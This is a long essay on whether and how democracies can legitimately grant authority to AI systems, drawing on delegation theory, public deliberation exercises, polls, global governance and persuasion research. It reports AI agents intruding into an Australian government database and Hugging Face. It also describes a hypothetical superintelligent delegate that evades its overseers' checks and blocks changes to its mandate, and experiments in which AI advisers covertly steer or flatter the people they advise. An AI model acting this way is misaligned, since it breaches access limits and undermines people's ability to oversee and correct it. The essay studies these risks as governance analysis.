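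Democracies also deliberately keep some decisions away from voters. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before an election and leave the inflation to their successors, so many countries let an independent central bank set the rates. Elected judges face similar temptations. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in 2004 that Pennsylvania judges gave longer sentences as their own re-election votes approached. If independence leads to better decisions about interest rates and criminal sentences, it might do the same for decisions about AI.

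In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions for such delegation to be legitimate. The table applies the main ones to central banks, to a body of experts that approves expansions of AI authority, and to an AI system that governs directly.

| Condition | Central bank | Expert body approving AI expansions | AI system governing directly |
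|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators can state the goal | Yes, such as 2% inflation | For narrow uses, such as a maximum error rate | No, since "govern well" can't be checked |
| The public's preferences about the goal are stable | Mostly | Perhaps on safety, much less on jobs | No |
| Politicians could not keep to the goal by themselves | Yes, because of elections | Yes, because of growth and rivalry with other countries | Sometimes |
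| The tools work, and outside experts can judge their use | Mostly | Only partly, since models may behave differently in tests | No |
| No major choices about values, or about who gets what | Roughly, though critics dispute it | For a retinal scanner, but not for replacing a workforce | No |
| The legislature can oversee the work | Yes, with effort | If it hires enough technical staff | Doubtful |

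Tucker also wants the legislature to set the agency's goals and powers after public debate, and the agency to publish the principles it will follow when using its discretion.

An expert body is best at resisting the temptations politicians face. A government that fears falling behind China, or likes the growth AI brings, has much the same reason to relax a safety rule as it has to cut interest rates early. An independent body could refuse, provided the legislature had protected it better than Congress and the White House have lately protected the nuclear regulator. Expert bodies are worst at settling questions of values. Few people mind the FDA deciding whether an AI may read retinal photographs, partly because that decision doesn't change who holds power. A decision to let AI systems run most companies would change who has income and influence for decades.

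An AI system that governed directly would fail almost every condition. It would also differ from a central bank in how easily its powers could be changed. A parliament can change a central bank's mandate by passing a law, and the bank cannot stop it, but a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to block such a change.

### Voters for the ends, experts for the means

Voters and experts could share the decision, much as the British government and the Bank of England share monetary policy. Since 1997 the government has set the inflation target and the Bank has set the interest rate. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a similar division for democracy in general, in which citizens choose society's aims while experts and officials work out how to achieve them. Under such a division for AI, the public would decide which decisions people must always keep, what AI should be for and how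 much risk is tolerable. Experts would then judge whether a particular system stays within those limits.

Experts cannot judge evidence without making choices about values. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Showing that a drug is free of poison requires stronger evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

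In the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, METR's estimates fell on both sides of the threshold, depending on the method, so it was unclear from them whether the company had crossed it. Someone has to decide whether it is worse to raise a false alarm or to miss a real crossing. If a legislature had written the same threshold into law, it would have left that decision to whoever interpreted the estimates.

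People also choose goals partly by looking at the means. Almost everyone wants a cure for cancer, but Altman, in his remark about a bad sales pitch, assumes that many would reconsider once they knew how much control they would give up for it. A public that had approved "better medicine" as a general goal could fairly object when it learned what that required.

The objection weakens the compromise but doesn't defeat it. Legislators can decide who bears the burden of proof as well as set the limit, for example by requiring that a whole range of estimates fall below the limit before a company may proceed. Experts can publish where they used judgment, and refer a case back to elected politicians when the evidence allows more than one answer. Experts would still have plenty of influence over values, but other people could see it and overrule it.

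### When companies have asked the public

AI companies have experimented with asking people what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, recruited about 1,000 Americans to write principles for a chatbot, an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform, and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

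Anthropic then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The models did equally well at language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and religion. That model remained a research model, though Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models. Lovely considers such projects little more than market research, because the company alone decides whether and how to use the answers.

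The same year, OpenAI gave grants of $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for now. One team had representative samples of Americans discuss how a chatbot should handle subjects such as medical advice, and used GPT-4 to help turn the discussions into guidelines. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the finished guidelines, including at least 70% of every age group, political party and other demographic group the team checked. In August 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers to difficult prompts and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Their views mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI changed the Spec on some points and declined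 to change it on others.

Other projects have given people longer to think. In 2019 two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each spent five days hearing evidence on whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than explanations of its decisions. The 36 jurors mostly chose accuracy for medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, and gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. Most of them probably knew little about machine learning at the start, yet they drew a sensible distinction that many experts had missed because they treated explanation as good or bad in every setting. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected citizens over three weekends to advise on the EU's approach to AI. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab have held discussions on chatbots with people in several countries, and in 2025 the lab organised similar discussions on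 AI agents with companies including Cohere, Oracle and PayPal.

The Democracy Levels framework, which Aviv Ovadya and colleagues published in 2024 and developed further in 2025, ranks decisions by how much power an organisation has passed to a democratic process, from level 0, where the organisation decides alone, to level 5. At the lower levels, the public only informs a decision that somebody else makes. All of these projects rank near the bottom because their results did not bind any company. Anthropic and OpenAI made some changes afterwards, but the participants could not have required either company to make any.

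Participants were also asked only how a chatbot should behave, not whether a company should build a more powerful one or let it run the company's research. Companies can make binding commitments, as Meta did when it promised to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but no frontier AI company has made a similar promise to a citizens' assembly about its next model.

### What the polls asked

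Polls on broader questions about AI find most Americans wary. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. Among Pew's respondents, 52% were "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9% were "more excited than concerned", and 37% chose an answer in between. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five differently worded 2026 polls, in which between 55% and 77% said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

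In the survey closest to the question of a handover, Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 65% opposed a world without work and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. These people were rejecting AI that worked as its makers hoped, so better safety testing alone would not persuade them. But "major" is vague, and someone who wants humans to make all major decisions could still welcome a program that checks her eyes.

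The polls are much less useful as a way to decide. In the Blue Rose survey, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, whereas CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development, not stop it. The button question offered no middle course, which may explain much of the difference. A poll's sponsor can matter too. Gold reports that voters of both parties want the American public to decide the future of AI, not Silicon Valley billionaires. That poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, and few people would choose billionaires over the public.

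### Public buy-in before superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

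Requiring both scientific agreement and public buy-in is sound. Scientists could agree that a system is controllable while the public still does not want it, as the Blue Rose answers suggest, and an enthusiastic public could be wrong about the engineering. But the statement is only a few lines long and does not specify who would measure buy-in or how. If a favourable poll were enough, a company could keep rewording the question until it got one, or use its own AI systems to persuade people.

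Ireland's decision on abortion is a better model for approving a handover to AI. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners over several weekends and recommended ending the constitutional ban. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters chose to end the ban. The assembly's members had time to learn about the issue, politicians were accountable for the proposal, and the voters' decision bound everyone, including the government.

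A country couldn't go through this process for every expansion of AI authority, and most expansions don't need it. It would suit a few questions that a legislature would have to name beforehand, such as whether AI systems may take over the direction of AI research or any of the powers of elected officials. But the Irish voters were changing their own country's law, whereas a superintelligent system approved by one electorate would affect people in every other country.

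## Whose approval counts when a grant of authority affects everyone or cannot be undone?

Besides affecting people abroad, giving wide authority to a very capable AI system could be hard to undo. Irish voters can hold another referendum on abortion, but a later vote might not be enough to remove the system.

### Everyone affected, or everyone ruled

The all-affected-interests principle, which supported a hearing for claimants in the benefits office, demands much more when applied to whole countries. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, would give a vote to anyone likely to be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. He counts possible outcomes because nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it is made, and the result depends partly on who votes. Almost any government could do something that affects almost anyone, so he concludes that ideally everyone in the world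 would vote on everything. He thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake would vote at random. That seems optimistic, since people also vote out of loyalty or dislike.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but objects that the principle then loses its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

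The rival all-subjected principle gives a vote only to people who are subject to a decision. Andrić (2020), in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*, distinguishes a version that counts everyone the decision legally binds from one that counts everyone exposed to coercion by the state carrying it out. Both match the common view that people in one country should not vote in another's elections, even though the results may affect them. Both also fit the idea of democracy as self-government, in which those who must obey the rules make them.

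Suppose the United States licenses an AI model that decides on loans, and a bank in Kenya buys it. The licence does not oblige any Kenyan to do anything, and Kenya's parliament could ban the model. Under the all-subjected principle, Americans decide on the licence and Kenyans on the rules for Kenyan banks. Under the all-affected principle, a shopkeeper in Nairobi who might be refused a loan should also have a vote on the American licence.

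Suppose that Kenya, to save money on testing, passes a law accepting any model the United States has licensed. Andrić describes a similar case, in which a country called Lazyland adopts whatever traffic code its neighbour Bureaucracia has. Bureaucracia's speed limits then bind the Lazylanders, so the legal version of the all-subjected principle gives them a vote on those limits. Andrić counts this against the principle, because Bureaucracia never set out to govern anyone else and Lazyland chose to copy it. He is right about speed limits, but Kenya would be much less free to stop copying if it had no engineers who could test a model.

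Some systems reach people whose country never adopted them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health database. American law did not bind Australians, so the all-subjected principle gives them no say in whether the United States should let OpenAI run such agents. Defenders of the principle can reply that Australia may still demand an end to the intrusions and compensation for any damage. Those remedies are reasonable for a breached database, but not for irreparable harm. For that kind of risk, the all-affected principle gives the better answer.

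The all-affected principle need not give everyone an equal vote. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes a version that gives people influence in proportion to their stakes. Even so, nobody could organise a worldwide vote on each AI system, and Goodin himself doubts that global democracy is politically possible. The nearest substitute is an agreement among governments, each speaking for its own people.

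### What the United Nations can refuse

No UN body currently approves or refuses AI systems. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus briefs on particular subjects. The panel warned in its first report that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In September the panel examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its announcement of the findings, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

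The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum for governments and others. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first one in Geneva in July 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), and the next is in New York in May 2027. The participants disagreed about whether human rights should be the basis for AI rules, but the common theme was access to the technology.

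The Security Council could do more, at least in principle, because it can bind every UN member. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. On September 23, 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from advanced AI. Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to build biological weapons, and for ways to verify what models can do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Altman asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents. None of these measures would give the Council authority over a particular model.

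Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution, and at least two of them oppose international control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). Russia's delegate said that each state should decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). Britain was more willing, and will seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027 (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

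The United States had also objected to the scientific panel. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," an American representative said, according to the Inquirer, adding that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. The argument serves American interests, but it has some force. Goodin argues that a people may hand authority to a larger body only if that body responds democratically to their wishes. The UN would hardly meet this condition, since many of its members' governments do not answer to their own voters.

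Countries without frontier AI companies complain that others settle these questions without them. Görgen (*The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, 2026) points out that while the companies were asking the Security Council for rules, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were planning their own standards body. The White House commitment followed days later, and under it no public authority receives the companies' reports. OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August and told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox.

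Many of these countries also lack the means to judge an AI system for themselves. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, said countries of the Global South generally fall short in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting. He presented China as the country helping them, which is also a bid for influence.

But most of these governments want more AI rather than a veto over it, and the export controls of June 2026 show why. When the United States took Claude Fable 5 offline, users abroad lost it too, and their governments had no part in the decision. A country needs nobody's permission to keep a system off its own territory, but a decision that exposes other countries to serious harm, or cuts them off from something they have come to rely on, needs at least their governments' involvement.

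### Giving away the power to decide

A decision can also affect people not yet born, who cannot vote. Parents can speak for their children, but Goodin thinks that knowledge of later generations and concern for them fade quickly with distance. He proposes legislation that sets out duties to the future, and a commissioner who complains when the state breaches them. He admits that a majority could always ignore the commissioner, but says it would be acting undemocratically.

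John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that legislators hold their power as a grant from the people, and that the grant is only "to make laws, and not to make legislators". They may not transfer lawmaking to anyone else, because the people agreed to obey laws made by the body they had chosen. By this argument, a parliament that let an AI system write the law would be giving away a power that belongs to the voters.

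Locke's argument restrains legislators but not the people themselves, who could presumably choose a new lawmaker in a referendum. John Stuart Mill went further in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society should respect a person's choices about her own life out of regard for her freedom. Selling herself into slavery would end that freedom, so the same reason does not protect a choice to be "free not to be free". Goodin applies this to whole peoples, arguing that the reasons for letting today's electorate govern itself apply equally to tomorrow's, so today's electorate may not take that power away.

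One objection is that people bind their successors all the time. Americans live under a constitution from the 1780s that is very hard to amend, and governments borrow money that people not yet born will repay. People also make permanent choices in private life, such as having a child, and few people think these are invalid.

Most of these choices narrow later people's options without ending their power to choose. Americans can still amend their constitution, and a government can refinance its debt or default and accept the consequences. Germany's constitution forbids some amendments altogether, but the principles it protects this way include democracy. Locke's rule is too strict if it bars all delegated lawmaking, since legislatures let agencies write regulations and can take that power back. His argument still supports a narrower rule, that a legislature may delegate its authority only if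 it can take it back.

A harder objection is that refusing a permanent grant can also do permanent harm. If an AI system with lasting authority would have cured diseases decades sooner, the patients who died in the meantime cannot be brought back. That harm is a reason to use the system, but seldom a reason to make its authority permanent.

### A delegate that understands its principal

Delegating authority, unlike giving it away, requires that the principal can watch the delegate, judge the results and end the arrangement. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a superintelligent AI system would undermine all three abilities because it would understand its principal far better than its principal understood it.

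Legislators can normally oversee a central bank without following every argument about interest rates. They can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint another one. If one of these checks is weak, the others still help. Rost argues that with a far more capable delegate, all the checks would fail together, because each relies on the overseers' ability to judge the delegate's work. Such a system could also foresee which measures its overseers would use and influence those measures. Legislators might still have the legal power to remove it, but that power would be of little use if they could not tell when to use it or could not carry out the removal.

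Rost also expects the system's mandate to grow. Legislatures would give it authority over new subjects because it had done well on the old ones, it would exceed its limits in a crisis and get approval afterwards, and the boundaries between subjects would never be clear. Each expansion might be approved by a proper vote.

Rost considers the objection that judging a superhuman system by standards designed for humans guarantees his conclusion. He answers that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and the European Commission. This is a fair answer, though a sceptic could add that voters who dislike a government's results can remove it without understanding economics, provided they have a working way to do so. Rost's argument is therefore strongest for broad authority over matters where good results are hard to recognise, and weaker for narrow tasks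 with plain outcomes. He suggests limiting AI authority to areas where people can judge it by outcomes.

### A grid that parliament could not take back

Authority can also become permanent without superintelligence. Suppose a parliament lets an AI system run the national electricity grid, under an act that a simple majority can repeal. At first, a hundred engineers monitor it from the control room. The system does the job better than they did, and prices fall. By the third year it is coordinating four million car batteries second by second, which engineers could not do by hand, and the power companies have closed their old reserve stations. By the sixth year the engineers have retired, and the college that trained them no longer offers the course.

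In the eighth year a newspaper finds that the system has always cut off the same poor districts first during shortages. Parliament wants to repeal the act, but the grid company says that returning to human control would take three years, with regular blackouts. Parliament keeps the system and asks the supplier for changes.

Nobody broke the law, and the system did nothing to protect its position. Parliament had voted for an arrangement it could end, but over six years, without another vote, it lost the ability to end it. Such a grant can be revoked in practice only if the country can do without the system for as long as it takes to replace it. A clinic could manage for months without a program that reads retinal photographs, but a country can't manage for a week without electricity.

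A country can sometimes leave a large arrangement. Britain gave notice in March 2017 that it was leaving the European Union and left in January 2020, keeping most EU rules as British law while it decided which to replace. A parliament that switches off an AI system cannot keep the system's judgment in the same way.

### Hard to grant, easy to take back

Authority with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. Rome gave its dictators six months at most, and according to Rost, Cincinnatus resigned in 458 BC after only sixteen days. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. James Madison replied that the living also benefit from what the dead built, and that letting all laws lapse would cause chaos. His second point applies to the grid, because a parliament that could not run it without the system would renew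 the act every time. Renewal can also become a habit. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades.

Goodin favours supermajorities for big decisions such as amending a constitution. Requiring two-thirds of parliament to approve the grid system would prevent a narrow majority from imposing it. But the rule should apply only to granting authority, because if revoking it also took two-thirds, a minority could keep the system in charge.

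Repeated votes guard against passing enthusiasm. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional change twice in identical form, with a general election in between, so voters can remove the members who proposed it. An AI model would probably be out of date by the second vote, so parliament would have to vote on the power itself and leave approval of each model to a regulator. A supermajority or a second vote would not have helped once the engineers had retired.

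Regularly testing the ability to withdraw the grant would address that problem. Each region could run its part of the grid without the system for one weekend a year, and the operator would publish how long the change took and what went wrong. Keeping the staff and reserve stations would use up part of the savings, and some tests would cause blackouts. Parliament could also see from the results when the grant was becoming permanent. The tests could not prove that a system capable of resisting would give up control in a real withdrawal.

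An expiry date works best combined with these tests. Parliament would renew the authority only if the latest test had succeeded. After a failed test, the operator would have to rebuild its human staff before the system took on anything more.

The safest rule for some powers is never to grant them to AI systems. Frontier companies could keep lists of such powers for their own research but could also amend them, so a country would need to put its list in its constitution. The list could include making law, commanding the armed forces, running elections and deciding how much authority AI systems have. On Mill's argument, even a unanimous vote could not permanently hand over all these powers, because later voters would lose the means to govern themselves. Tucker's conditions for delegation support the same conclusion, since no legislature could oversee a body that controlled the legislature's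 own powers.

However, a constitution binds only one country. If another country gave those powers to an AI system that could act across borders, the first country's list would protect its institutions from its own politicians but not from that system. The list would therefore have to be part of a treaty, with a way to check that each government complied.

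## Does approval count if AI systems influenced the people who gave it?

A constitutional list or a treaty is only as good as the judgment of the voters and officials who approve it. Many now ask chatbots to explain issues, use AI to draft reports, and read safety evidence that AI systems collected and summarised. When a proposal would give AI more authority, the company that supplies these tools may benefit from its approval.

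AI systems and AI companies can influence an approval in three ways. A chatbot can persuade voters and officials, a reviewer can come to depend on an AI agent's proposals and summaries, and a company can spend money on politics, which does not require AI.

### Talking voters round

In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against another person or against OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates that had a winner. Without those facts it did about as well as a human.

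Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the following year, chatbots moved opposing voters around ten points.

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective instruction. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also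 made them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions before and after a text conversation. Among the human persuaders, random members of the public could win £10, and the others competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

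| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further AI moved it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, whether or not they were true. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

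Most of the effect wears off. When the same team contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A two-point effect could decide a close referendum, but only if most voters had such a conversation and the chatbots all argued for the same side. The participants were paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes on the subject, which is more attention than most voters give to AI policy. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so a real voter could have the conversation many times.

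Some evidence of AI influence comes from ordinary use. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that researchers examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found signs that it had distorted the user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300, and the user's actions in about 1 in 6,000. These rates are low, but they cover only serious cases. The study did not look for mild shifts in political opinion, which would matter more here.

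In the persuasion experiments, the researchers told the models which side to take, so the results do not show whether chatbots favour more authority for AI when nobody tells them what to argue. Anyone could test this by asking each company's models the questions that pollsters ask about AI regulation, many times and in different wordings, and publishing the answers next to the company's lobbying positions.

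### The trial behind the 86% figure

Experts who review AI proposals may be more exposed to AI influence than voters, because they work with an agent for hours. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin published by Anthropic, describes the trial.

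In one experiment, 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Their task was to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should extend or end an advice programme for its members. They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as measuring the harvest per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

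Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, reports that participants sided with the agent on 86% of the method choices, where chance would give 50%. When a participant had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched. In explaining their choices afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

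The 86% covers only the method choices. On the final recommendation, the agent's side made a difference of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But the four coin flips on method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one, so an agent that settles the method also largely determines the recommendation.

The trial has other limits. It used one task with invented data, the participants did not know farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of such analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Above all, they instructed the agent to take a side. But without that instruction, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so real analysts who use the same model are likely to get the same preferences from it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers'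 warning that many teams relying on one model could reach a false consensus, and that this could make reviews of AI safety less independent.

The agent also helped. According to IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. An office that banned AI from its reviews to stay independent would therefore make more mistakes.

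More expertise may not solve the problem. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes 20 professionals who did the same data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, and the experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's work in detail. In the trial of 50 analysts, by contrast, neither experience nor education reliably weakened the agent's influence. This is probably because experts are good at finding errors, and the agent's preferences in the trial were not errors.

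An organisation also cannot find out by asking its reviewers whether AI influenced them. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The altered prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as they swayed students', but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it. Similarly, Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the analysts' reports could look sound while resting on choices the analysts had barely considered.

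### What reaches the person who signs

The official who approves an expansion is usually further from the evidence than those analysts were. At Anthropic, AI systems summarise the few records of agents' activity that reach human reviewers, and Pistillo and colleagues note that the company has not extensively evaluated this step. AI systems also produce some of the tests for new models and analyse the results. The executive who signs a risk report may be the last of several people to accept an AI's framing of the question.

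In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described how a manager may hold the formal right to decide while real authority belongs to the subordinate who knows the details, because the manager has little choice but to accept what the subordinate proposes. The gap between formal and real authority can be very wide with AI. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an essay by the software company Unless, cites Anthropic's figures on Claude Code's requests to carry out actions. Users approved 97% of the requests, and human review caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for an automated check.

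Automated checks are better than human reviewers at spotting dangerous commands, so it is sensible to use them for that. Whether an AI agent should have the right to run such commands is a different kind of question, and a reviewer who has got used to approving 97 requests in 100 is badly prepared to answer it.

### Companies that spend on politics

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Meta set up political committees of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The companies disagree about regulation, but the argument is largely between firms that sell the technology.

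Campaign spending probably changes fewer votes than people fear. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. Campaigns have more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow their party, and a referendum on AI could well be that kind of vote.

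Money does buy access to policymakers. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with its local supporters. Offices that learned the supporters were donors made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as other offices did. Legislators and officials make most decisions about AI authority without a public vote, so access matters more for these decisions than advertising does.

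### Reasons, framing and manipulation

Not all of this influence invalidates an approval. A voter who changes her mind because a chatbot showed her accurate evidence has better grounds for her vote than before, even if the chatbot was very skilled at presenting it.

Framing is harder to judge. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Only 18% chose radiation when the figures were given as survival rates, but 44% did when the same figures were given as death rates, and doctors were just as susceptible. We usually still accept that a patient swayed by the wording has consented, because every doctor has to phrase the figures somehow, but we expect a careful doctor to give them both ways.

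Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but many hold that it bypasses a person's judgment instead of engaging it, for example through false claims, hidden motives or invented urgency. Doctors and lawyers treat consent as invalid when the person who benefits from it obtained it by deception, and there is no reason to apply a looser standard to approval from officials or voters.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues that shows how easily such influence could go unnoticed. They asked 233 people to rate four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial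 decisions and 20 in emotional ones, and more than three-quarters of the people they misled still called them helpful. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the groups rated the options alike beforehand, so the difference came from the conversations. So an approver's sincere statement that the AI was useful and did not pressure her is weak evidence that it treated her fairly.

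The agent in the trial of 50 analysts falls between persuasion and manipulation. It told no lies and each of its arguments was fair, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and nobody knew it was arguing for one side. A barrister also argues one side, but the jury knows this and hears from another barrister. Honest but one-sided advice makes an approval weaker evidence of what the approver would have decided after hearing both sides. This doesn't invalidate the approval, as deception would, but it is a good reason to keep it provisional.

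Slow changes of preference are the hardest case, because there may be no false statement or moment of pressure to object to. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study of two weeks of conversations from 38 people, in which models often agreed with users more when they had information about them. After several years with an assistant like this, an official might find human colleagues slow and quarrelsome, and see little harm in doing without them.

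The philosopher John Christman proposed a test that applies here. Roughly, a preference is a person's own if she would not reject it after learning how she came to have it. An official who trusts an AI system because it has handled ten thousand cases well would pass. She might not pass if she learned that her assistant had been flattering her views for years. The test works better for one official than for an electorate, since nobody can trace how millions of people formed their opinions. It also doesn't help when a person has changed so much that she would now approve of the process that changed her.

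### Newspapers did this too

One might object that other people and institutions have always influenced voters' opinions. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the American towns it reached between 1996 and 2000. Lobbyists draft clauses that legislators vote through, and civil servants choose which options to show ministers, yet the resulting laws are still generally accepted as valid.

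The objection is right that influence alone cannot invalidate an approval, or no approval would be valid. The usual reply, that AI works on a larger scale, is not decisive by itself. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could also help a small charity argue against a rich company. A large volume of accurate claims could also leave voters better informed.

A stronger reply is that AI influence can come from a common source. A country with ten newspapers has ten editors, and a reader who distrusts one paper can buy another. But if a minister, her advisers, the opposition and the journalists covering them all consult the same two or three models, one model's preferences can reach all of them at once, and their agreement can look independent. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers would gain influence by deciding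 which positions their models will argue for.

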